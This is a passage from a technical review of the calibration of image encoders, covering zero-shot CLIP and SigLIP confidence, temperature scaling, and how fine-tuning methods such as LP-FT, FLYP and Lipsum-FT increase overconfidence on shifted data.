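Two closer comparisons, between individual encoders in the study, favour pretraining on ordinary photographs over satellite images, but neither isolates the choice of images as the cause. The first is between two encoders pretrained with DINOv3, a method that doesn't use labels. The satellite encoder had a higher ECE than the photograph encoder under level-three cloud (0.33 against 0.26), noise (0.71 against 0.28) and blur (0.20 against 0.09), but it is a ViT and the other is a convolutional network.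 The second compares the same satellite encoder with a ViT of the same size class pretrained on labelled photographs. The satellite encoder again had the higher ECE under all three corruptions, but the pretraining methods differ.

The study's results also differ from those of Minderer and colleagues on how well calibration on clean images can guide the choice of a model. Minderer and colleagues found that the model families with the best calibration on ImageNet also had the best calibration on shifted images. Among the 16 encoders here, the ranking by ECE on clean images was almost unrelated to the ranking under level-three cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). This may be partly because the encoders' clean ECEs were so close, ranging from 0.020 to 0.064. Three of the four test sets had only about 1,000 images, so noise could easily have changed the order.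 Under cloud, by contrast, the ECEs ranged from 0.09 to 0.65.

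## How well calibrated zero-shot CLIP models are

No task labels have shaped the confidence of a zero-shot CLIP model, so its calibration depends on what happened in pretraining.

### From class names to probabilities

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each produces an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and pretraining brings the embeddings of an image and its caption close together. To classify a picture, the developer first puts each class name into a template (a prompt) such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding $t_k$, one per class, and the image encoder turns the picture into an embedding $v$. (OpenAI's standard recipe uses 80 templates and averages the results for each class.)

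CLIP then computes the cosine similarity between $v$ and each $t_k$, a number between −1 and 1 that is higher when two embeddings point in more similar directions. It multiplies all the similarities by the same number $s$, the scale, to get the logits, and a softmax turns these into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\,s\cos(v,\,t_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\,s\cos(v,\,t_j)}}$$

Suppose there are two classes, with similarities of 0.27 and 0.24. At a scale of 100, the logits are 27 and 24, and the confidence is 0.95. At a scale of 50, the logits are 13.5 and 12, and the confidence is 0.82. With no scaling, the confidence is 0.51. The predicted class is the same in all three cases.

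Some scaling is necessary. With 1,000 classes and a scale of 1, even an image with a similarity of 1 to the right class and −1 to all the others would get a confidence of only 0.007. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that the raw similarities of CLIP and its relative SigLIP give nearly uniform probabilities.

Confidence also depends on the list of classes. At a logit scale of 100, a lead of 0.03 in cosine similarity gives a confidence of 0.95 when there is one other class, but 0.02 when there are 999 others, all trailing by the same 0.03.

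Temperature scaling divides CLIP's logits by a temperature $T$, which is equivalent to changing the scale CLIP learned in pretraining from $s$ to $s/T$.

### How pretraining sets the scale

CLIP learns by contrastive training. In each step it receives a batch of $N$ images with their captions and has to work out which caption belongs to which image. For image $i$ the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\,s\cos(v_i,\,t_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,s\cos(v_i,\,t_j)}},$$

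and the full loss, given in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), also includes the reverse task of finding the image for each caption. The scale is one of the parameters that training adjusts. Since this loss is a negative log-likelihood, CLIP in effect fits its own temperature during pretraining, but it fits it to the task of matching captions.

CLIP's pretraining task, matching images to captions, differs from classification. The original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), reports that OpenAI used batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. Most of the wrong captions in such a batch have nothing to do with the image, whereas a classifier may have to choose among 100 breeds of dog. Captions from the web are also worded differently from classification prompts such as "a photo of a husky".

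In theory, the softmax of a perfectly trained CLIP model would give correct probabilities for any list of equally common captions, because the model's scores would measure how much more often each caption goes with this image than with images in general. But the probability of a caption can differ from the probability that the image shows what the caption names, since someone who posts a photograph of a husky may write about the snow.

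OpenAI also limited the scale to 100 during training. *MuMIC* (2022) reports that the limit was meant to prevent unstable training, so calibration was not the reason for it. The scale started at about 14 (a temperature of 0.07). *Mind the Gap* (2022) reports a final temperature of 1/100, so the scale ended at the limit.

A high scale does not by itself make a model overconfident, because the encoders adapt to it during training. In *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023), models trained at a fixed temperature of 0.01 separated matching from non-matching pairs by smaller margins than models trained at 0.07. Knowing whether a scale suits a particular list of classes requires measuring the model's calibration on those classes.

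### The first measurements

Minderer and colleagues included two of OpenAI's CLIP models in their 2021 survey, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and one with a ViT-B/32. CLIP worked from the class names alone, while all the other models had trained on ImageNet labels. They concluded that CLIP was "well-calibrated given its accuracy", meaning that its ECE was low compared with that of similarly accurate models. Galil and colleagues also placed zero-shot CLIP among the architectures that tended to estimate their own uncertainty well on ordinary ImageNet images.

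Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*. They tested nine CLIP models that others had trained on public data, mostly on LAION, a collection of image-text pairs from the web. The table gives the average ECE over three datasets with the model's own scale, with a temperature fitted on ImageNet, and with a temperature fitted on labelled images from each test dataset.

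| Image encoder | Pretraining data | ECE, unscaled | ECE, ImageNet temperature | ECE, temperature fitted on each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 0.047 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 0.039 | 0.027 | 0.008 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 0.063 | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 0.047 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 0.067 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.009 |
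| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC15M | 0.267 | 0.076 | 0.026 |
| ResNet-50 | CC12M | 0.266 | 0.062 | 0.033 |

The two ResNets, pretrained on about 12 to 15 million pairs, were very badly calibrated. The table can't show whether the small datasets or the architecture caused this, because no ResNet was pretrained on a large dataset. The ViTs had moderate calibration errors, and in all three pairs of models with the same encoder, the model pretrained on more data had the lower ECE.

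A single temperature fitted on ImageNet improved every model's calibration, even though the test datasets had different images, classes and numbers of classes (10 in CIFAR-10, 397 in the scene collection SUN397). For a given model, the best temperature was roughly the same across datasets and prompts. It was about 1.55 for one model and 1.35 for another, which would reduce a scale of 100 to about 65 and 74, so both models had been overconfident. The ImageNet temperature still wasn't optimal, and using labels from the test dataset itself reduced the error much further.

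These results conflict less than the two conclusions suggest. Minderer and colleagues compared OpenAI's models with ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy, while Levine and colleagues measured the absolute calibration error of CLIP models trained by other groups. A model can have an ECE of 0.05, be better calibrated than classifiers of similar accuracy, and still become better calibrated with a new temperature.

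### How raw calibration depends on the pretraining data

A larger comparison showed how much calibration depends on the choice of CLIP model. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2023) tested 51 zero-shot CLIP models and 127 ImageNet classifiers. The extended version, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), tested 84 zero-shot models. The test sets were ImageNet, the five ImageNet shifts and a set of video frames.

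Before temperature scaling, zero-shot CLIP models were not consistently better calibrated than ImageNet classifiers. Models pretrained on LAION-80M, a subset of LAION with 80 million pairs, were much worse than classifiers trained only on ImageNet. OpenAI's models, pretrained on its own 400 million pairs (often called WIT), formed a separate cluster from the LAION models. Tu and colleagues point out that the favourable 2021 finding came from WIT models.

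The effect of the data is easiest to see among models with the same type of image encoder. The table shows seven models that use a ViT-L/14, with averages over ImageNet test sets, most of which are shifted.

| Pretraining data | Accuracy | ECE, unscaled | ECE, ImageNet temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIT (OpenAI) | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| LAION-400M | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| LAION-2B | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
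| MetaCLIP-400M | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| DFN-2B | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| CommonPool-XL | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CommonPool-XL, filtered | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Three of these models have an accuracy of 0.72, yet their unscaled ECEs are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.11. Neither accuracy nor the type of encoder can explain this difference. Most of it disappears after temperature scaling, when all seven ECEs lie between 0.03 and 0.06. The training data, or the settings used with it, seem mainly to have affected how well the learned logit scale suited ImageNet classes.

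Data curation, the filtering of image-text pairs from the web for quality, made the models more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. Filtering CommonPool-XL with a CLIP model raised accuracy from 0.72 to 0.75 and unscaled ECE from 0.03 to 0.08. With a ViT-B/16 and a smaller version of the same pool, filtering raised accuracy from 0.43 to 0.53 and unscaled ECE from 0.06 to 0.11.

The choice of prompts had a fairly small effect. Tu and colleagues tried seven sets of prompts on OpenAI's models, including a single template, the standard 80 and several sets written by large language models. For the ViT-B/16 model, accuracy ranged from 0.57 to 0.60 and unscaled ECE from 0.05 to 0.07. Most of the machine-written prompts improved accuracy without improving calibration. In the earlier version of the study, they found a lower calibration error with one template than with 80, but in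 the later averages the two errors are equal to two decimal places.

Class names can still cause failures that a good template won't prevent. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) reports that SigLIP classified 92% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with English class names and 15% with Swahili ones. The images were the same, so distribution shift can occur in a zero-shot classifier's text as well as its images. This comparison covered only accuracy, but the model would be badly overconfident with the Swahili names unless its confidence fell almost as much as its accuracy.

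### One temperature for many test sets

Zero-shot CLIP's calibration looks much better after temperature scaling. Tu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each model on half of the ImageNet validation images, then tested it on the other half and on the shifted sets. The ImageNet half counts as in-distribution by convention, although no zero-shot model had trained on ImageNet labels. At a given accuracy, the scaled zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than the other groups, including CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, both in-distribution and under shift. On ImageNet-A, the temperature fitted on ImageNet lowered the ECE of CLIP models but did not clearly lower it for the others.

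A follow-up study examined how far such a temperature can travel. Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, tested 35 image-text models, including CLIP, SigLIP and BLIP, which learns partly from captions it has generated itself. With a temperature fitted on ImageNet, their average ECE fell to 0.05, while that of the ImageNet classifiers rose to 0.15. They then changed one feature of the calibration data at a time:

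- **Classes.** A temperature fitted on CIFAR-10, with its ten classes, greatly reduced ECE on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.
- **Level of detail.** A temperature fitted with broad classes such as "bag" worked nearly as well on narrow ones such as "backpack" as one fitted on the narrow classes, and the reverse also held.
- **Number of images.** The error stopped falling after 40 to 50 images, even on tasks with 345 or 1,000 classes, where most classes had no image in the calibration set.
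- **Prompts.** A temperature fitted with one randomly chosen template also worked for the other templates and for machine-written descriptions.

The small number of images is the least surprising of these results, since there is only one number to fit. Vector scaling, which fits separate parameters for each class, needed about 5,000 images.

These properties make it possible to calibrate a model without any real labelled images. Tu and colleagues used GPT-3 to write descriptions of each class and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to draw one picture per class. Temperatures fitted on these pictures reduced the average ECE on four groups of ImageNet-Sketch classes from 0.17 to 0.07. The final ECE was 0.05 or less in three of the groups, but in Living17, a group of animal classes, it only fell from 0.22 to 0.12. The rank correlation between the models' average confidence and their accuracy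 also rose from 0.76 to 0.93, which made confidence a better guide to which model was most accurate.

Temperature scaling made the ImageNet classifiers' calibration worse on average, probably in part because some of them were already underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current image classifiers are typically underconfident on in-distribution data and become better calibrated, or slightly overconfident, under shift. Fitting a temperature on clean images removes the underconfidence that offsets the effect of the shift, as it did for EfficientNet-NoisyStudent. The gap between 0.05 and 0.15 in the comparison with CLIP may therefore be partly due to the scaling. For a developer who expects shifted data, a recent classifier without temperature scaling may be an alternative to a rescaled CLIP model.

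### Newer image-text models

SigLIP drops the competition between captions. Its loss asks of each image-caption pair separately whether the two belong together. *Language as a Label* (2025) argues that this makes its scores flatter when it has to choose from a fixed list, and reports worse calibration for SigLIP than for OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP 2 when all of them use the same temperature. The test was a small one, on images of everyday postures. With a temperature of its own, SigLIP did well in the extended study by Tu and colleagues, which also covered two other kinds of image-text model:

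| Model | Accuracy | ECE, unscaled | ECE, ImageNet temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| ViTamin-L | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

ViTamin-L is the clearest exception to the rule that temperature scaling fixes these models' calibration. It was the most accurate of the four models and by far the worst calibrated. Its ECE before scaling equaled its error rate, and the two were also nearly equal for the smaller ViTamin-Base (0.37 and 0.38). A classifier with confidence close to 1 on almost every image would produce this pattern. Raising the temperature should correct such overconfidence, but ViTamin-L still had an ECE of 0.17 after scaling, and Tu and colleagues do not explain why.

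Calibration figures for the newest image-text models are scarce, and much recent work still starts from OpenAI's CLIP. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives zero-shot results for CLIP on ten specialised datasets. The average ECE was 0.044, ranging from 0.016 on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, to 0.091 on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. The miscalibration tends to be overconfidence in wrong answers. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) reduced this overconfidence by treating the embeddings as uncertain, and accuracy stayed about the same.

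### What "well calibrated" means here, and possible reasons

The claim that CLIP is well calibrated on shifted data can mean that its raw probabilities are about right. This is true of some models, including several of OpenAI's, but not of others that are just as accurate. The claim can also mean that a temperature fitted on one dataset still calibrates the model on another. This is true of most image-text models tested so far. It is the more unusual property, because a temperature fitted for an ordinary classifier often fails under shift.

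The most common explanation for the second property is that a zero-shot model has never been fitted to the task's labels. An ImageNet classifier performs best on images like those it was trained on, so a temperature fitted on them is too low for harder images. Zero-shot CLIP has no such advantage on ImageNet. The closest test of this explanation is to fine-tune the same CLIP weights on ImageNet, and Tu and colleagues found that this raised calibration error on every test set.

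Training only the last layer on a task may be enough to stop a fitted temperature from carrying over to shifted data. When Lehmann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on frozen satellite encoders, a temperature fitted on clean images did not reduce the ECE under simulated cloud, which was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. These were different encoders under a severe corruption, so the result is only suggestive for CLIP. Avoiding the task's labels does not guarantee that a temperature will carry over either, as the ViTamin results show.

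A simpler explanation is that CLIP loses less accuracy under shift. The base-sized *SigLIP 2* (2025) model, for example, classifies 78.2% of ImageNet images correctly and 73.6% of ObjectNet images. Suppose an ImageNet classifier's accuracy falls from 85% on ImageNet to 55% on sketches, while a CLIP model's falls from 65% to 55%. Temperature scaling on ImageNet sets their average confidence to 85% and 65%. If both then lose 10 points of confidence on sketches, the classifier is overconfident by 20 points and CLIP is not overconfident on average, even though its confidence fell no more than the classifier's.

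Tu and colleagues compared models with similar accuracy on each test set. That does not rule this out, since the two models in the example are equally accurate on sketches. Ruling it out would require comparing models with similar accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted set.

Two other possible explanations have less support. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture explains much of the difference between ImageNet models, but a convolutional ConvNeXt and a ViT-B/16, both CLIP models pretrained on LAION-2B, had almost the same calibration. Both had an accuracy of 0.64, and their ECEs were 0.12 and 0.13 before temperature scaling and 0.05 after it. The softmax over captions does not seem essential either, since SigLIP did well with its own temperature.

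Captions might also teach a model to be less certain. A caption usually mentions only part of what an image shows, so even a perfect image encoder could not be sure which caption belongs to a given image. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) trained models on captions that mentioned more or fewer of an image's attributes. They found that missing information drives the modality gap, the tendency of image and text embeddings to occupy separate regions, and they interpret the gap as a by-product of how the model handles uncertainty. Their experiments concern the gap rather than calibration error, so it is unclear whether fuller captions would make CLIP's confidence more or less reliable.

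## What full fine-tuning does to calibration

Without any task training (zero-shot), OpenAI's CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder classifies about 68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Full fine-tuning, which continues training all the weights of the image encoder on labelled images from the task, usually improves accuracy on that task and can improve it a lot. However, the fine-tuned model is usually much more overconfident on shifted data than the zero-shot model.

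### Four ways to fine-tune CLIP

Standard fine-tuning first turns the zero-shot model into an ordinary classifier. The text embedding of each class name becomes one row of weights in a final linear layer, the head, so the classifier initially makes the same predictions as zero-shot CLIP. Training then drops the text encoder and adjusts the head and the image encoder together to lower the cross-entropy, the negative log-likelihood of the training labels.

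LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) first trains only the head, with the encoder frozen, and then trains both. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) recommended it for keeping accuracy high on shifted data.

*Finetune like you pretrain* (2022) proposes FLYP, which fine-tunes with the contrastive loss used in pretraining instead of cross-entropy. It turns each label into a caption, so "husky" becomes, for example, "a photo of a husky". Training updates both the image and text encoders, and the model still classifies by comparing an image with class names.

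Lipsum-FT uses cross-entropy but adds a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model. Nam, Heo and Lee (2024), in *Lipsum-FT*, feed the text encoder strings of random tokens, which mean nothing, and record how strongly each image matches them. If $r_1, \dots, r_M$ are the embeddings of these strings, $v(x)$ is the current embedding of image $x$ and $v_0(x)$ its embedding before fine-tuning, the penalty is

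$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(r_m \cdot v(x) - r_m \cdot v_0(x)\bigr)^2.$$

Moving an image embedding far changes its match with at least some of the random strings, so the penalty keeps it near its original position.

### Accuracy and calibration after fine-tuning on ImageNet

*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim et al., 2023) compared the four methods on CLIP ViT-B/16 and introduced its own, CaRot. It fine-tuned the model on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet and the five ImageNet shifts.

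| Method | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, five shifts | ECE, ImageNet | ECE, five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.683 | 0.584 | 0.057 | 0.074 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.815 | 0.575 | 0.088 | 0.219 |
| LP-FT | 0.825 | 0.599 | 0.051 | 0.147 |
| FLYP | 0.827 | 0.594 | 0.064 | 0.184 |
| Lipsum-FT | 0.833 | 0.610 | 0.038 | 0.091 |

Standard fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy by 13 percentage points and hardly changed average accuracy on the shifted sets, but it tripled the average ECE on those sets. The other methods raised ECE less, though none was as well calibrated on shifted data as the zero-shot model.

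LP-FT had a slightly lower ECE than the zero-shot model on ImageNet but twice the ECE on shifted data. A developer who checked only in-distribution data would conclude that LP-FT had improved calibration.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of each method, because Oh and colleagues trained each one on a different schedule. They trained the encoder for ten epochs in standard fine-tuning, for five in LP-FT (after five epochs on the head alone), and for ten in FLYP at a third of the learning rate. The shorter encoder training in LP-FT and the lower learning rate in FLYP could explain some of their lower calibration error.

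### Lost accuracy or added confidence

Oh and colleagues' tables don't list mean confidence, but it can't be higher than accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum if a model is overconfident in every bin. The table below gives this sum as an upper bound for the zero-shot model and as an estimate for the model after standard fine-tuning, on the assumption that the fine-tuned model is overconfident in every bin.

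| Test set | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | ECE, before | ECE, after | Mean confidence, before (at most) | Mean confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.683 | 0.815 | 0.057 | 0.088 | 0.740 | 0.904 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.619 | 0.717 | 0.055 | 0.147 | 0.674 | 0.863 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.777 | 0.701 | 0.054 | 0.116 | 0.831 | 0.818 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.500 | 0.440 | 0.097 | 0.300 | 0.596 | 0.740 |
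| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.483 | 0.491 | 0.085 | 0.254 | 0.568 | 0.746 |
| ObjectNet | 0.542 | 0.526 | 0.078 | 0.275 | 0.620 | 0.801 |
| Average of the five shifts | 0.584 | 0.575 | 0.074 | 0.219 | 0.658 | 0.794 |

On average over the shifted sets, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points while mean confidence rose by at least 13.6 points. Higher confidence therefore accounts for more than 90% of the increase in ECE. On ImageNet-V2, accuracy rose by ten points, but ECE still rose because confidence increased by about twice as much.

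ImageNet-R, the set of artistic renditions, is the exception. Accuracy there fell by almost eight points. ECE rose by less than that, so the drop in accuracy alone could explain the increase.

### A second set of measurements

Nam and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the same type of encoder, fine-tuning it on ImageNet and, separately, on the photographs in DomainNet. Each shifted figure below is an average over four test sets. For ImageNet, these are the ImageNet shifts other than ObjectNet, and for DomainNet, they are its paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches.

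| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, standard | ECE, zero-shot | ECE, standard | ECE, Lipsum-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.682 | 0.828 | 0.019 | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| ImageNet | Shifted sets | 0.593 | 0.571 | 0.046 | 0.134 | 0.064 |
| DomainNet photographs | DomainNet photographs | 0.825 | 0.885 | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.007 |
| DomainNet photographs | Shifted sets | 0.583 | 0.547 | 0.044 | 0.158 | 0.081 |

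Nam and colleagues report lower ECEs than Oh and colleagues. Part of the reason may be that Nam and colleagues fine-tuned at a third of the learning rate, but this can't explain why the zero-shot model's ECE on ImageNet also differed, at 0.019 in one study and 0.057 in the other. The two groups must also have set up or scored the model differently, so their absolute ECEs are not comparable. The relative increase was similar, with standard fine-tuning multiplying the average ECE on the four ImageNet shifts that both groups tested by about 2.8 in one study and 2.9 in the other.

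On DomainNet, fine-tuning left the ECE unchanged on photographs but more than tripled it on the shifted images. This shows even more clearly how little an in-distribution check can reveal about calibration under shift.

Nam and colleagues also report NLL, which depends on accuracy as well as calibration. On ImageNet-V2, NLL improved from 1.49 to 1.13 because the gain in accuracy outweighed the worse calibration. On ImageNet-Sketch, it worsened from 2.25 to 2.55 despite a slight rise in accuracy, because the fine-tuned model was overconfident in its wrong predictions.

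Calibration also seems to depend on what a method tries to preserve. Penalizing the distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights barely helped, with an average ECE of 0.131 on the ImageNet shifts against 0.134 for standard fine-tuning. Distillation, which trained the model to stay close to the zero-shot model's outputs, lowered the average ECE to 0.073. A stronger weight penalty might have done better, but small changes in weights can evidently produce large changes in confidence.

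### Other encoders and a wider survey

The ranking of the fine-tuning methods depends on the encoder. With CLIP's ResNet-50, Oh and colleagues found average ECEs on the five shifts of 0.096 for the zero-shot model, 0.280 after standard fine-tuning, 0.327 after LP-FT and 0.213 after FLYP. LP-FT, the best calibrated of the three methods on ViT-B/16, was the worst here. Accuracy on the shifted sets stayed between 41.6% and 42.7% for all four models, so added confidence again accounts for nearly all of the increase in ECE.

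With the larger ViT-L/14, the zero-shot model had an ECE of 0.071 and FLYP 0.147. Standard fine-tuning and LP-FT were both worse, but their order is unclear because the paper's summary table lists 0.204 for standard fine-tuning and 0.252 for LP-FT, while the detailed table in its appendix reverses the two figures. In either case, both methods also lowered the model's accuracy on shifted data by five to seven points, which explains more than a third of the increase in ECE.

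Tu and colleagues studied 44 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, with several types of encoder and sources of pretraining data. They found that fine-tuning raised both accuracy and calibration error on every test set, and only a few models were better calibrated than their zero-shot versions. Oh and colleagues also found that fine-tuning worsened calibration, but their ViT-B/16 lost accuracy on three of the five shifted test sets. Fine-tuning can therefore worsen calibration without lowering accuracy.

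Some of the 44 models were fine-tuned on ImageNet-12K, a larger labelled collection, before they were fine-tuned on ImageNet. This made them better at recognising unrelated images but did not improve their calibration. Tu and colleagues also saw no obvious trade-off between accuracy and calibration among the ImageNet classifiers without image-text pretraining. The trade-off may be specific to CLIP because a zero-shot model's confidence has not yet been fitted to the task's labels.

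### Why cross-entropy adds confidence

Guo and colleagues noted that a model can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by becoming more confident, even after its accuracy has stopped improving. Suppose a training image of the first class has logits of 2, 1 and 0, which give a loss of 0.41. Doubling the logits doesn't change the predicted class but cuts the loss to 0.14, and tripling them cuts it to 0.05.

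In general, if training multiplies the logits $z_j$ of an image by a factor $c$, the loss for true class $y$ is

$$L(c) = -c\,z_y + \log \sum_j e^{c z_j}, \qquad \frac{dL}{dc} = \sum_j p_j z_j - z_y.$$

The sum in the derivative is an average of the logits, weighted by the probabilities $p_j$, so it can't exceed the largest logit. When the true class has the largest logit, the derivative is negative and scaling up the logits always lowers the loss. Scaling them up can raise the loss only on misclassified images. If a model classifies every training image correctly, no finite logits minimise the loss.

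Multiplying the logits by $c$ is the same as dividing them by a temperature of $1/c$. Training with cross-entropy therefore resembles temperature scaling, except that it uses the training images, on which the model makes unusually few mistakes.

If a two-class model gets 99% of its training images right and has the same gap between its two logits on every image, its loss is lowest when the gap is 4.6, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.99. If a shift then halves the gap and reduces accuracy to 70%, confidence falls, as it should on unfamiliar images, but only to 0.91, which is still far above the accuracy.

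*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) reports this growth in RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. On RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, logits and head weights kept growing as the training loss fell. Linear probing enlarged the head most, raising its norm (overall size) from 0.78 to 31, because it trains only the head. Full fine-tuning left the norm at 0.78, which suggests that its larger logits came mainly from changes in the encoder.

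LP-FT starts fine-tuning with the enlarged head, and Tomihari and Sato's analysis shows that this has two effects. For a given error on the training data, doubling the size of the head doubles how far a training step moves the encoder's features but quadruples the resulting change in the logits. So a model with a large head can fit the task while changing its features very little, which may protect its accuracy on shifted data. But a large head also tends to produce large logits and overconfident predictions. The balance between these effects might explain why LP-FT helped one CLIP encoder and hurt another, though Oh and colleagues did not test this.

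In RoBERTa, the enlarged head made little difference to the final ECE, which was 0.217 for LP-FT and 0.212 for standard fine-tuning on the ordinary RTE test set. A fitted temperature reduced these to 0.055 and 0.051, so most of the error came from logits that were too large overall. Tomihari and Sato studied only language models and did not measure calibration on shifted data. For CLIP, the evidence of larger logits is the rise in confidence calculated above.

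FLYP shows that fine-tuning can worsen calibration even without a separate head. Its logits come from cosine similarities, which can't exceed 1, but its loss still falls as each image moves closer to its own caption and further from the others. Its ECE on the shifted sets was two and a half times that of the zero-shot model.

### Feature distortion

Kumar and colleagues instead argue that fine-tuning damages the pretrained features, because it changes them for inputs like the training data but not for other inputs. A head fitted to the changed features then works badly on the unchanged ones.

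An example shows how this can happen. Suppose the right output for an input $(x_1, x_2)$ is $x_1 + x_2$. The model computes a feature $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ and multiplies it by a head $h$. After pretraining, the feature is already correct, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and the head starts at 0. All the fine-tuning examples have $x_2 = 0$.

- Linear probing changes only $h$, which rises to 1. The model is then right for every input.
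- Fine-tuning raises $h$ and $b_1$ together until their product is 1. With very small steps, it ends at $h \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$. Since $x_2$ is always 0 in training, $b_2$ never changes. The model is right on all the training data, but for the input $(0, 1)$ it gives 0.79 instead of 1.
- LP-FT starts fine-tuning from $h = 1$, where there is no error left to correct, so it leaves the good feature alone.

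Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. When the pretrained features are good and the head starts from random values, fine-tuning has a larger error than linear probing on inputs far from the training data, even with early stopping.

The experiments cover ten shifted test sets, mostly with ResNet-50 encoders. Accuracy on these sets averaged 59.3% after fine-tuning, 66.2% after linear probing and 68.9% after LP-FT. The features also moved roughly as predicted. On Living17, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167, while LP-FT moved both by about 0.001.

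None of this is direct evidence about calibration. The proof uses squared error on a numerical output, so it involves no probabilities, and the experiments compare accuracy. Distorted features would raise the ECE if they lowered accuracy while confidence stayed high. This may well have happened to the ViT-L/14 models above, but it can't explain much of what happened to ViT-B/16, whose average accuracy on shifted data fell by less than one point.

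Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, tested whether protecting the pretrained features also protects calibration. They used pretrained ResNet-50 encoders and measured root-mean-square calibration error. The feature similarity in the table compares each fine-tuned encoder with the pretrained one, where 1 means no change.

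| Training data | Method | Feature similarity | Accuracy, shifted | RMS calibration error, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 0.68 | 0.875 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-10 | LP-FT | 0.79 | 0.868 | 0.114 |
| DomainNet sketches | Standard | 0.61 | 0.452 | 0.362 |
| DomainNet sketches | LP-FT | 0.92 | 0.799 | 0.110 |
| Living17 | Standard | 0.78 | 0.717 | 0.071 |
| Living17 | LP-FT | 0.99 | 0.826 | 0.126 |

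The Living17 result is the hardest to reconcile with feature distortion as an explanation of miscalibration. LP-FT left the features almost unchanged and was eleven points more accurate on shifted images than standard fine-tuning, yet its calibration error there was nearly twice as large. Its in-distribution calibration error was lower, at 0.022 against 0.113, so in-distribution calibration again failed to predict which method would be better calibrated under shift. On DomainNet, LP-FT was far better calibrated, but standard fine-tuning had largely failed at that task, classifying only 76% of ordinary test sketches correctly, compared with 89% for a linear probe.

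For CLIP's vision transformers, even the theory's claims about accuracy are in doubt. Nam and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the features and found no notable difference between in-distribution and shifted images on ImageNet. On DomainNet, the features of shifted images moved further, the opposite of what the theory predicts. LP-FT reduced the movement, but its average accuracy on the four ImageNet shifts was 53.3%, against 57.1% for standard fine-tuning. Oh and colleagues found LP-FT more accurate than standard fine-tuning with the same type of encoder, so its benefit seems to depend on the details of training.

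One reason may be how the head is initialized. In the theory, the head starts out random, and its early errors distort the encoder. Standard fine-tuning of CLIP initializes the head with the class-name embeddings, which already work well, so linear probing improves it less.

Nam and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning weakens the connection between CLIP's image and text embeddings. Across the methods they tried, the more fine-tuning changed how well images matched random strings, the more accuracy the model lost on shifted data relative to in-distribution data. This evidence, too, is about accuracy rather than calibration. Lipsum-FT penalises that change and has low ECE, which fits their explanation, but the penalty may also improve calibration by stopping the logits from growing.

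### Better than training from scratch, worse than zero-shot

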